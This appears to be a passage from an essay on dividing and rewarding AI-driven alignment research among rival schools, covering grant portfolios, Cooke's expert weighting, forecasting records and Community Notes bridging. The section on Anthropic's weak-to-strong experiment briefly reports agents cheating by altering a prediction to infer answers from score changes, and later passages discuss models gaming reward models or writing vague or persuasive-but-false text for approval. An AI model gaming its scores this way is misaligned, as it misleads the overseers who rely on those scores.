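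*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) showed that the benefit of having fewer contacts depends on the model's parameter values, so it is a poor reason to tell real scientists to share less. The benefit of transient diversity, in which a group explores different approaches before settling on one, held up better. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many other ways of improving group decisions work by prolonging this period. Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that the same mechanisms do harm when they delay agreement on a theory that works, and suggest that funding bodies could coordinate who studies what.

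A developer assigning agent runs is in much the same position as such a funding body. It can reserve runs for an agenda that currently looks weak while still sharing all the results, so it doesn't need isolation or stubbornness to keep that agenda going. But reserving those runs permanently would repeat the mistake of Zollman's stubborn communities, so the developer has to revise each agenda's share as evidence comes in.

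### How philanthropists divide money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to AI safety groups among others, has used a form of portfolio for years. In its S-process, several recommenders each state how much good an extra dollar would do at each applicant, for every level of funding. The funder, the investor Jaan Tallinn, states in a similar way how much to defer to each recommender. In the 2021 version, software then cycled through the recommenders, allocating $1,000 at a time to the applicant each one valued most at that point. According to the fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-process recommendations announcement* (2021), the design generally favours projects that excite at least one recommender over projects that everyone likes.

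Having each school state how much it values each additional run fixes a serious flaw in the simple portfolio. With 60 runs on A, 30 on B and 10 on C, the average score is 6.4 from the empirical school, 4.4 from the conceptual school and 4.2 from the formal school. They score D, the compromise, at 7, 7 and 6. If the hundredth run on the same kind of work is as valuable as the first, every school would prefer 100 runs on D to the portfolio. But if a second run is worth half as much as the first, the empirical school values a second run on A at 4.5 and a first run on D at 7, so it would choose D for its own next run.

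In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund added a Synthetic Mean Recommender, which averages all the recommenders' values with equal influence. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommendations, of which $3.58 million came from this artificial recommender. The rest came from three tracks of human recommenders, two of which focused on the values of freedom and fairness.

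Individual grants show how much the method can matter. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long a centre of the conceptual school, received $1,561,000 of its $1,607,000 from the freedom track and nothing from the synthetic mean. FAR AI, another safety research group, received $676,000 of its $919,000 from the synthetic mean. These figures don't show how much each group would have received under either method alone, since a recommender may give less to a group that others have already funded.

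The fund also did not fix the shares in advance. It had expected the freedom track to direct $2 million to $4 million, but the track directed $13.99 million. Tallinn could adjust the weights during the round, so the funder's judgment still had a large influence.

A process that relies on stated returns also gives people a reason to overstate them. The 2021 software assumed by default that the value of each extra dollar fell linearly, reaching zero once the applicant could use no more. Suppose the first dollar scores 10 and the fund stops giving when the next dollar would score 5. An applicant that could use $200,000 would get $100,000, while one that persuaded recommenders it could use $400,000 would get $200,000. A school could win more agent runs in the same way, by overstating how much useful work its agenda has room for.

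Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, divides money among four worldviews, such as one focused on global catastrophic risks and another that includes animals. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky gave the original argument in *Worldview Diversification (2016)*, where he guesses that in some causes ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. The power of 0.3 in the table comes from this guess. Suppose there are ten worldviews, one of which is five times as good as each of the others. Putting all the money into the best one achieves 5 × 2 = 10 units of good, while spreading it evenly achieves 5 + 9 = 14. Spreading evenly loses its advantage once the best worldview is nine times as good as each of the others.

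Karnofsky also argues from fairness that people with different values, not knowing who would end up rich, might agree that whoever did would support everyone's causes up to the point of diminishing returns. The rich person would lose at most half of what they could have achieved for their own cause, and the others would gain far more. Rival schools could accept a portfolio for the same reason if none of them knew which one AI companies would favour. In practice they have a fairly good idea that it would be the empirical school, which therefore has less reason to agree.

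Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* now relies more on the claim that some values can't be measured on a common scale. Its approach bases each worldview's share on how credible that worldview seems overall, without a precise formula, and the resulting split won't maximise good by any single standard. This approach suits disagreements about the purpose of research better than disagreements about whether a method works, which have a common standard even if nobody can apply it yet.

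### Nine AI researchers with different starting points

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Anthropic, April 2026) tested whether dividing up research directions helps AI agents. Teams of nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which is training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. This setup stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it did as well as a model trained on correct answers.

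Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. In one team, each agent started with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. That team reached 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. A second team without assigned directions improved more slowly and finished with a lower score, though Anthropic reports that it still reached almost three times the human score.

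Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of 11 families of methods and tracked how evenly the agents spread across them. The undirected agents soon concentrated on a few families, such as self-training, while the directed ones stayed spread out. But in earlier trials, giving agents specific ideas that Claude had written in advance led to much worse results, partly because those ideas also fell into a few families and partly because many that sounded good failed in practice.

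This is good evidence that copies of one model won't diversify by themselves, and that a little direction can fix this. It suggests that a school should give its agents a direction and leave the details to them. But the experiment varied only the starting points. All 18 agents were optimizing the same score, so it can't show whether agents trained on rival schools' reward models would find more than agents trained on a pooled one. It also compared only one team of each kind.

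The 0.97 depended partly on the setting. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and when Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on a production model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. Some agents also cheated, for example by changing a single prediction and inferring the correct answer from the change in score. A portfolio gives agents several reward models to exploit instead of one, but a trick that works on just one school's model would waste only that school's share of the research effort.

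### Agendas that depend on one another

The formula for the shares adds up the schools' results as if each were useful alone, but many agendas are complements, so each makes the other more valuable. For example, a definition of deception is of little use until someone can measure deception, and without a good definition they may measure the wrong thing.

Suppose the value of empirical and conceptual work is the square root of the product of their runs, so that either is worthless without the other. The table's split of 78 and 20 runs is then worth about 39 units, while an even split of 49 runs each is worth 49. Credences in the schools no longer affect the best split, because the developer needs both kinds of work whichever school is right.

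Sharing results captures some of this value. Coefficient Giving reports that lessons from one cause often improve its work in another, and the agents in Anthropic's experiment could read one another's findings and reuse one another's code. Joint projects are harder because each school may wait for the other to provide the resources. A developer could reserve some runs for proposals that need both schools' methods, much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives its synthetic mean a separate budget.

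### Work that another school considers harmful

Some researchers think that a rival school's work does damage, whereas this section has so far assumed that a school can at worst waste its share of the research effort. For example, Wei Dai's argument about legible problems implies that benchmark methods could hasten the release of systems with flaws nobody has noticed.

Suppose a benchmark run is worth 1 if the empirical school is right, −2 if the conceptual school is right and 0 if the formal school is right. With credences of 60%, 30% and 10%, its expected value is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The developer should be indifferent to whether the run happens, yet a portfolio would still give the empirical school most of the effort. A process that needs only one enthusiast to approve a run is especially prone to this mistake, because the enthusiast is often the person who has underestimated the harm.

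If every school could veto any project, very little research would probably get done. The schools could bargain instead. For example, the conceptual school might give up five of its 30 runs if the empirical school agreed not to publish methods that also make models more capable. A reward model can't negotiate such a deal, so each school would need people to speak for it.

### Decisions that cannot be split

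Kitcher's work also shows when dividing research is a bad idea. Suppose two theories have probabilities q₁ and q₂ of being true, which add up to one, and a true theory has probability p of overcoming its current problems if enough people work on it. Having everyone work on the true theory is worth u₁, and having everyone work on the false one is worth −u₁. Settling the question through divided work is worth u₂, which is less than u₁ because some of the effort went to the wrong theory. If there are enough people to give both theories a proper chance, dividing them is better when

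p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

If the probabilities are 60% and 40% and p = 0.5, dividing effort is worthwhile when u₂ is more than 40% of u₁. If the probabilities are 90% and 10%, it is never worthwhile. Urgency has a similar effect because it raises the value of acting on the right theory from the start.

Some decisions can't be divided among the schools. A company that gives 30% of its agent runs to conceptual research still has to either release a model or hold it back. Suppose releasing the model gains 1 if the empirical school is right that it is safe, loses 10 if the conceptual school is right that it is unsafe, and makes no difference if the formal school is right. With credences of 0.6 in the empirical school and 0.3 in the conceptual school, the expected value of release is 0.6 − 3 = −2.4. The company should therefore hold the model back, even though the empirical school, which has twice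 the conceptual school's credence and a larger research budget, would release it.

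## Giving more weight to raters with better track records

Headcount and the developer's own opinion are weak evidence of which raters are usually right. A developer could instead test raters on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. This works only for questions of fact, since nobody can build a record of being right about preferences.

### How Cooke's classical model sets the weights

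The best-known method of this kind is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s. Public agencies have used it to estimate risks from nuclear accidents, volcanoes and contaminated food. As set out by Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, it works like this:

1. The analyst chooses test questions from the experts' field. The experts don't know the answers, but the analyst does or soon will.
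2. For each question, every expert gives a low value that the answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle estimate, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding.
3. The analyst gives each expert a calibration score, which is high if the answers fell inside and outside the ranges about as often as the expert implied.
4. The analyst also gives each expert an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.
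5. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores if the calibration score reaches a cut-off, and zero otherwise.
6. The analyst uses these weights to average the experts' probability distributions for the questions that matter.

The three values divide the possible answers into four intervals, with probabilities p of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Let s be the share of the N answers that fell in each interval, and w the interval's share of the whole range of plausible answers. Then

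calibration = P(X ≥ 2N × Σ s ln(s / p))

information = average over questions of Σ p ln(p / w)

where X follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Calibration is roughly the chance that an expert with accurate probabilities would do at least this badly through bad luck.

Suppose three raters each predict the results of ten experiments, and every result is a percentage between 0 and 100. For simplicity, the raters predict different experiments of similar difficulty, and each rater gives the same range every time, with 50 as the middle estimate.

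| Range | Results below the range, in its lower half, in its upper half, above it | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 75 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 40% |
| 40 to 60 | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.15 | 0.45 | 60% |
| 45 to 55 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0% |

With a cut-off of 0.05, the third rater gets no weight, because only four of the ten results fell inside ranges that should have contained nine. The second rater gets more weight than the first because the second rater's ranges were much narrower and still fairly reliable. In practice, Cooke chooses whichever cut-off gives the combined panel the best score on the test questions. Under this rule, experts maximise their expected score in the long run only by stating what they really believe.

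Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, warn against reading much into a difference between calibration scores such as 0.83 and 0.39. In their example, two experts give identical ranges and differ only in four middle estimates. The expert who gets all four exactly right receives the lower score, 0.39, because the formula counts how many answers fall on each side of the middle estimate but ignores how close they are to it. A score below 0.05 is a clearer sign of poor calibration.

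### Whether performance weights beat equal weights

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared the two approaches in 33 studies by their combined score, which is calibration multiplied by information. Performance weights scored higher in 32 studies when the same questions were used to set and test the weights. For a fairer comparison, Colson and Cooke set the weights using about 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights then scored higher in 26 studies. If the two approaches were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would occur about one time in a thousand.

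*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) is a larger analysis, covering 49 studies and 530 experts. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the studies because they produced narrower ranges. On questions held back for testing, though, they were slightly less reliable, with calibration averaging 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights.

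Performance weighting has a smaller advantage for single-number predictions, which are closer to ratings. The simplest method, averaging the experts' middle estimates, typically had 1.65 times the error of performance weighting and 1.46 times the error of combining the full distributions with equal weights. Performance weights therefore reduced the error by only about 12% compared with equal weights.

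Asking for ranges made more difference than the choice of weights. In one panel, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200, but the average of their middle estimates was 533. When their ranges were combined into one distribution, its middle was close to 200 under either set of weights. A developer who averages raters' single scores is doing something like averaging the middle estimates, the least accurate of these methods. Asking raters for a range around each score might help more than testing them, at least where the score is an estimate of a fact.

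Critics have found a weaker advantage for performance weights. Robert Clemen left out one question at a time, set the weights using the rest, and tested them on the omitted question. Performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they expanded the sample to 40.

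Cooke replies that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both have the same weight and the panel predicts 50%. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the first expert's record looks four times as good, so the panel gives heads a 68% chance and the missing tail only 32%. Leaving out a head has the opposite effect, so the panel does badly on every toss.

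The example is contrived, but when there are only ten or so questions, removing one can change the weights a lot. Independent confirmation would still be valuable, because Cooke designed the model and co-wrote both large validation studies. Both sides also rely on held-back test questions, because the questions experts are consulted about rarely get answers.

In another test, of whether good records are just luck, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers to each question among a panel's members, 1,000 times per panel. If differences between experts were random, a real panel's average calibration would exceed that of 95% of its shuffled versions in about two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Some experts really are better calibrated, although Cooke and colleagues estimate that random variation could explain the differences in about a fifth of panels.

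### What alignment raters could be tested on

Hanea and Nane consider the best test questions to be predictions about the same subject as the questions that matter. Predictions about a neighbouring subject are acceptable, as are existing but unpublished answers about the same subject. For alignment raters, there are at least three possible sources:

- **Unpublished experiments.** Raters could predict how far a training method will lower a model's deception score before a lab releases the result. Automated research could supply plenty of these questions, since the agents that Chen and colleagues studied tried 1,601 methods. Raters who had already seen the results would have to sit out.
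- **Replications.** Raters could predict whether a published finding will hold on a different model, and how large the effect will be. This would reward people who can tell a solid result from a fragile one.
- **Later model behaviour.** Raters could predict how often a company's next model will cheat on a fixed set of tasks. This comes closest to asking whether today's findings carry over to more capable systems, but each answer may take months.

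Even the third kind concerns only a related subject if what matters is how a method would work on a system far more capable than today's.

The form of the test matters too, because Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that skill at one kind of task transfers to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another. A rater who gives excellent ranges might therefore be poor at choosing between research plans. A more direct test would be to have raters score plans as usual, then run a random sample of the plans and see which raters' high scores went to plans that worked. Running only the highest-rated plans would hide cases where a rater wrongly rejected a good one.

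A short test can also produce unstable weights. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 questions, but even 16 were too few to prevent this in a study of melting ice sheets with 20 experts. The weights depended heavily on which 13 of the questions the analyst used to set them. Of the eight experts who ever received weight, seven had all of it under some choices of questions and none under others. A developer could limit these swings by averaging the performance weights with equal weights.

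Raters would also need supervision during the test. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. An unsupervised rater could therefore earn extra weight by submitting an AI's answers.

### Forecasting records on AI

Experts have a mixed record of predicting AI results. In a 2022 tournament, 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) answered questions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the forecasts on the first 38 questions whose answers became known. On four measures of AI progress, including a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from superforecasters.

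Across all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and energy, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts would deserve more weight on the AI questions but not on the full set, so whoever chooses the questions strongly influences the weights. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a formula that extended current trends. Based on track record, the formula would deserve at least as much weight as the forecasters, although it can't judge research.

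More recent forecasts also tended to underestimate AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to such a problem in September 2026. Alexander reports that earlier that summer, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one within the year.

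These records show how well people forecast the speed of AI progress, not how well they can predict whether a particular alignment experiment will work. A developer who relied on them might give the most weight to company leaders, but their good forecasts of what AI can do are little evidence that they can judge safety research.

Many of the misses also had a common cause. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, so many of Todd's forecasts assumed a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. The calibration formula treats each answer as separate evidence. If ten benchmark results all exceed an expert's ranges because AI advanced faster than expected, the calibration score falls below one in a trillion, even though the expert made essentially one mistake. Test questions should therefore depend on as many different factors as possible.

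In the same tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks. Giving accurate forecasters more weight would therefore have barely moved the panel towards either the worried or the unworried. Accurate forecasters might still be better judges of long-term risk, but that can't be checked until the long-term outcomes are known.

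### Whether the weights would favour one school

The main objection to using track records in a mixed pool has four premises:

1. Raters can build a record only on questions that get answers fairly soon.
2. In alignment research, most such questions concern experiments on present-day models.
3. Empirical researchers will probably do best on these questions because they run such experiments.
4. Skill at predicting these experiments may not carry over to judging conceptual arguments, theorems or methods for much more capable systems.

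If all four hold, weighting raters by track record would give the empirical school more influence over every kind of research without evidence that it judges every kind better. This resembles legibility bias, except that it favours raters whose skill is easy to check instead of research that is easy to check.

In the ten-rater example, doubling each empirical rater's weight raises output A, the benchmark method, from 6.3 to 7.31. Output D, the experiment on a disputed prediction, rises only from 6.9 to 6.94, so A ranks first. A overtakes D once each empirical rater counts for more than 1.5 times as much as each of the others. Cooke's model can produce far larger differences in weight. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke analysed, the best expert's calibration score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's.

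The first two premises seem right for much of the field, but the third is less certain. Someone who runs experiments may be too confident in their own methods, and a conceptual researcher who expects most methods to fail on new models could predict replications well. People concerned with future systems can also make checkable predictions. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly reaches superintelligence, included many specific predictions about 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked them in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts. However, a good record on the speed of AI progress wouldn't show who is right about alignment methods.

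The fourth premise matters most and is the hardest to test. Cooke's studies show that skill persists across similar questions in one session, but not that people who predict today's experiments well are also better at judging an argument like output B, which claims that a whole class of methods will fail.

A defender of track records could reply that a school making no checkable predictions has earned no extra weight. That is partly fair, because conceptual researchers who expect a method to fail can often say what the first sign of failure would be, and refusing to do so should count against them. Rival schools could also register such predictions together.

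But weights are relative, so giving empirical raters more weight reduces everyone else's influence, including that of raters who have no track record rather than a bad one. Some conceptual claims also predict the same results as rival claims for now, such as the claim that the decisive failures will appear only once models can deceive their supervisors.

One compromise is to use track records only within schools. The developer first fixes each school's total share of the weight, then divides that share among its members according to their records. Suppose the three conceptual raters had given output A scores of 0, 1 and 5 instead of 2 each. If the rater who gave it 5 had the best record and received half of the school's share, and the other two received a quarter each, the school's average would rise from 2 to 2.75. A's overall average would rise only from 6.3 to about 6.5, and D would still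 be in first place.

Each school could then have its own test questions. Hanea and Nane suggest separate panels when a study covers several sub-disciplines, because nobody knows how well experts' knowledge extends to neighbouring fields. Formal researchers could predict which conjectures will be proved within six months, which is a more practical test now that AI has solved hundreds of open mathematical problems. Conceptual researchers could predict which arguments will survive a set period of criticism. But if the school's own members decide whether an argument survived, the test may reward agreement with the school more than good judgment.

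In the ten-rater example, the formal school has only one rater, so weighting within schools makes no difference to it. Weighting within schools also can't determine how much total weight each school should get. To decide that, the developer would need questions that every school accepts as a fair test of its views.

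## Rewarding research that rival schools both endorse

A developer who can't decide how much weight each school deserves could instead use bridging, which rewards what is endorsed by people who usually disagree with one another, such as raters from rival schools. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) developed the idea in *Bridging Systems* for social media feeds, public consultations and group discussions, to increase understanding and trust across divides. One pattern they look for is diverse approval, where someone's work wins over people who would normally oppose them. Approval doesn't require agreement. For example, a conceptual researcher can endorse an experiment as worth running while expecting the method it tests to fail.

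### How bridging differs from averaging and voting

Suppose we place the six empirical raters from the ten-rater example at +1 on a scale and the other four at −1. A simple bridging score is the rating we would expect from a neutral rater at 0, which is halfway between the two sides' averages. The benchmark method, A, averages 9 on one side and 2.25 on the other, so it gets 5.6. The experiment on a disputed prediction, D, averages 7 and 6.75, so it gets 6.9.

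The table compares this score with other rules, before and after an empirical rater replaces a conceptual one.

| Rule | A before | D before | A after | D after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 6.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| Votes when raters choose between A and D | 6 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Lowest score from any school | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Bridging score | 5.6 | 6.9 | 5.7 | 6.8 |

The new rater lifts A to first place on the mean but barely changes the bridging score, because another empirical researcher's approval of a benchmark method is expected. Majority rule favours A throughout, although all of A's votes come from one school.

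The worst-school rule also chooses D, but the two rules can differ when a single school objects. If the empirical and conceptual raters gave an output 7 and the formal rater gave it 0, its worst-school score would be 0 and its bridging score would be 6.1.

### How Community Notes works

The largest bridging system is Community Notes, in which volunteers write notes correcting or adding context to posts on the social network X. Other volunteers rate each note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful.

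The team that built the system described its method in *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), named after an earlier version. It uses the kind of factor model described earlier for finding schools, with rater u's predicted rating of note n written as

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

Here μ is the overall tendency to rate notes as helpful, iᵤ is the rater's leniency, and fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the rater and the note. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness score. X shows a note if iₙ is at least 0.40. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), the current version also requires fₙ to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, along with some smaller conditions.

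A program finds all these values, without being told anyone's politics, by minimising

Σ (rᵤₙ − r̂ᵤₙ)² + 0.15 × (μ² + iᵤ² + iₙ²) + 0.03 × (fᵤ² + fₙ²)

where the sum runs over all ratings. The last two terms are penalties on large values, a technique known as regularisation. The penalty on iₙ is five times the penalty on fₙ, so the model explains as much approval as it can by shared viewpoint before crediting the note itself.

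Suppose many raters at +1 like a note, and their ratings are 0.6 higher than μ and leniency predict. If nobody else rates the note, any iₙ and fₙ that add up to 0.6 will fit. The penalty is smallest when iₙ = 0.1 and fₙ = 0.5, so the note stays hidden. If equally many raters at −1 like it just as much, only iₙ = 0.6 and fₙ = 0 will fit, and the note passes. Wojcik and colleagues chose the heavier penalty on iₙ because they considered showing a bad note worse than missing a good one.

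The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that it now works like adding about nine ratings of zero to every note:

iₙ = r̄ × k / (k + 8.97)

where k is the number of ratings and r̄ is the average amount they leave to explain. A note with r̄ = 0.6 needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40. With only ten ratings, r̄ has to be at least 0.76.

### Accurate notes that arrive late or never

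The notes that X shows seem accurate, at least on subjects with good evidence. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. Vaccine claims are easier to check than most claims about future AI.

Wojcik and colleagues also tested whether bridging selects better notes than a supermajority rule requiring 84% of raters to find a note helpful. In a survey experiment, people who saw notes chosen by the supermajority rule were 22% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note, and those who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41% less likely. But the team used that survey to choose its algorithm, so the 41% is probably too high. In a later survey, the chosen algorithm's notes reduced agreement by 26%.

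Because of this caution, X shows only 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post appeared. By then, most misleading posts are well past their peak audience. Many hidden notes have enough support but too few ratings. Laprevotte examined 529,847 hidden notes that failed only the 0.40 threshold in a reconstruction of X's main model. About a third would pass if they received enough further ratings like the ones they already had.

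A day's delay matters less for research than for a viral post. But a training reward that covered only one in ten outputs would waste most of the raters' work. A developer could avoid this by using iₙ as the reward, without a threshold.

### Training AI writers on bridging scores

Li, De and colleagues (2025) propose roughly this in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. A reward model would predict how various types of raters would judge a note, and a program would turn those predictions into an expected iₙ. Reinforcement learning would then train a language model to write notes with a high expected iₙ. People would still decide which notes X shows.

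X's largest AI note writer, the Community Writer, puts part of this idea into practice. One of its two writing models is a version of Grok, X's language model, trained further on what people had found helpful in earlier notes. In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that reached helpful status, while using only 22% of all ratings. Miller and colleagues don't specify the training reward. The system also selects promising posts, filters its drafts and deletes notes that start badly, which would raise its success rate even if the extra training had not improved the writing.

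Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. The AI notes usually arrived later and received fewer ratings, and X showed 13% of them, compared with 18% of the human notes. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had a higher average helpfulness score than the human notes, 0.21 compared with 0.18.

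On X, an AI also drafts notes and revises them in response to volunteers' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that these revisions generally raised helpfulness scores, with the biggest gains when suggestions challenged a draft's main claim. Encouragingly, this suggests that changing a note's substance, and not only its tone, can win it wider approval, although the finding rests on only 285 revisions.

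These results make Community Notes the closest existing test of a bridging reward for AI-written work, but the results measure approval more than accuracy. Li and colleagues warn that a model trained to maximise helpfulness scores might learn to write persuasive but false notes. Research plans are also much longer than notes and harder to check against a source. The closest experiment on alignment research, by Ye and Benton, used a single AI judge, so it could not test a reward for agreement between rival raters.

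### A survey paper that beats the experiment

In the ten-rater example, bridging rewards D, which might settle a dispute between the schools. But if the AI can also write a careful literature survey that every rater scores 7, the survey beats D on the mean (7.0 to 6.9), the worst-school score (7 to 6) and the bridging score (7.0 to 6.9).

The bland literature review from the earlier discussion of pooled rewards ranked first in comparisons but lost on average scores. Asking for scores doesn't prevent bland reviews from winning here, because every school honestly thinks the review deserves a 7. The first such review may well deserve that score. But raters judge each output separately, and reinforcement learning repeats whatever scores best, even though the hundredth review of the same literature is worth very little.

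Ovadya and Thorburn foresaw a similar problem on social media, where people of all political views might approve of puppy videos without understanding one another any better. Li and colleagues expect AI-written notes to become bland and "optimally inoffensive", and suggest also rewarding notes that try something new. In the ten-rater example, a bonus of 0.2 for producing a new result would rank D first again. But someone would have to judge what counts as new, and a large bonus would encourage novelty for its own sake.

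Bridging also can't reward research that nobody has written. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of fact-checking in different languages, points out that bridging algorithms don't correct bias by omission. If a policy has stopped proposing theorems, there are none to compare with its surveys and experiments.

### Shared mistakes, lone critics and vague claims

Bridging does not protect against mistakes that rivals share. Ovadya and Thorburn give the example of people on the left and right sharing a prejudice against a minority. Both sides could endorse a note expressing that prejudice. Likewise, a research plan built on a false assumption common to every school would lose no reward for it.

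Bridging can also override a correct minority view. Suppose the output that scored 7 from nine raters and 0 from the formal researcher contains a fatal flaw that only the formal researcher noticed. Its bridging score of 6.1 still beats A's 5.6. The worst-school rule would have penalized the flawed output, but it would also let the same person block good work. A developer could instead ask for written reasons whenever one rater's score is far below the rest, and show those reasons to the other raters before they finalize their scores.

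The 2022 version of Community Notes went further and removed some dissenters. It ran the model on everyone's ratings, then excluded raters whose early judgments matched the resulting verdicts less than 66% of the time. Together with a similar test of people's own notes, this removed about half of the raters. The filter was meant to keep out careless and malicious people, but it could also exclude a researcher who was right before everyone else.

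An AI can also win broad approval by writing vaguely. Output B argues that a whole class of methods will fail, and its bridging score is 5.0 because empirical raters give it a 2. If the AI wrote only that such methods "may face serious obstacles", every school might give it a 6, which would earn the vaguer version a higher reward. Raters could counter this by also scoring clarity, as LMCA's raters do.

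Organised voting can also defeat bridging. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note on X that had reached helpful status when a Telegram channel urged its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote it down. The note lost that status after about a day. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes, which would be one or two people in a pool of ten.

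### Correctness and clarity instead of direction

A defender of bridging could reply that most of these problems come from using it to choose a research direction. Raters on X have the narrower task of judging whether a note helps people understand a post, and two people can agree on that while disagreeing about immigration or taxes. Rival schools can likewise agree on an experiment's flaws even if they disagree about its importance.

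If two schools each wrongly accept 20% of flawed results, and their mistakes are unrelated, requiring both to approve lets through only 4%. If each school recognises 80% of sound results, both will approve 64% of them. Rejecting the other 36% seems reasonable where errors could mislead later research. Requiring both to approve makes less sense when choosing a research direction, because an unusual project may be worth trying even if only one school believes in it.

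If all schools judge correctness and each school's reward model scores importance, as suggested earlier, a developer could therefore use bridging for the correctness judgments. Output B could pass if empirical researchers found its argument clear and free of obvious errors, even though they would never choose to work on it. The survey would pass easily, but it would then be compared with other outputs on importance, where it is less likely to get a 7 from every school.

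This reply answers the objections about blandness and unpopular directions fairly well. It doesn't help with mistakes the schools share, or with raters whose opinion of a research direction affects whether they judge the work correct.

### Why ten raters may be too few

Community Notes can infer raters' positions because it has so many ratings. Even in 2022, Wojcik and colleagues had 124,241 ratings from 3,261 people after dropping notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten. TASTE's proposals had four ratings each, so the same filter would have dropped all of them.

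In a small pool, misplacing a single rater can make an output falsely appear to bridge rival schools. Suppose the model mistakenly puts one of the six empirical researchers at −1 with the conceptual and formal raters. That person's 9 for output A now looks like surprising support from the other side, and A's bridging score rises from 5.6 to 6.3. A rater could cause the same error on purpose by siding with a rival school on outputs they don't care about, then backing their own school on the ones they do.

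X's penalty on iₙ would also make the threshold impossible to reach with very few raters. With one rater from each of the three schools, r̄ would have to be 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer could weaken the penalty, but chance agreement between a few raters would then count for more.

Wojcik and colleagues also used a single scale, because adding a second improved their predictions very little. In the ten-rater example, a single scale hides the formal school, so an output could appear to bridge the divide without any support from that school.

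Some newer methods need fewer ratings. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) gives better raters more influence instead of weighting everyone equally after accounting for ideology. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its support is at least as strong and as broad as that of several notes X has already published. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule would have published 75% of the notes that X published, typically 0.9 hours sooner. But it still requires support equivalent to about eight typical ratings, and alignment research has no comparable archive of past decisions.

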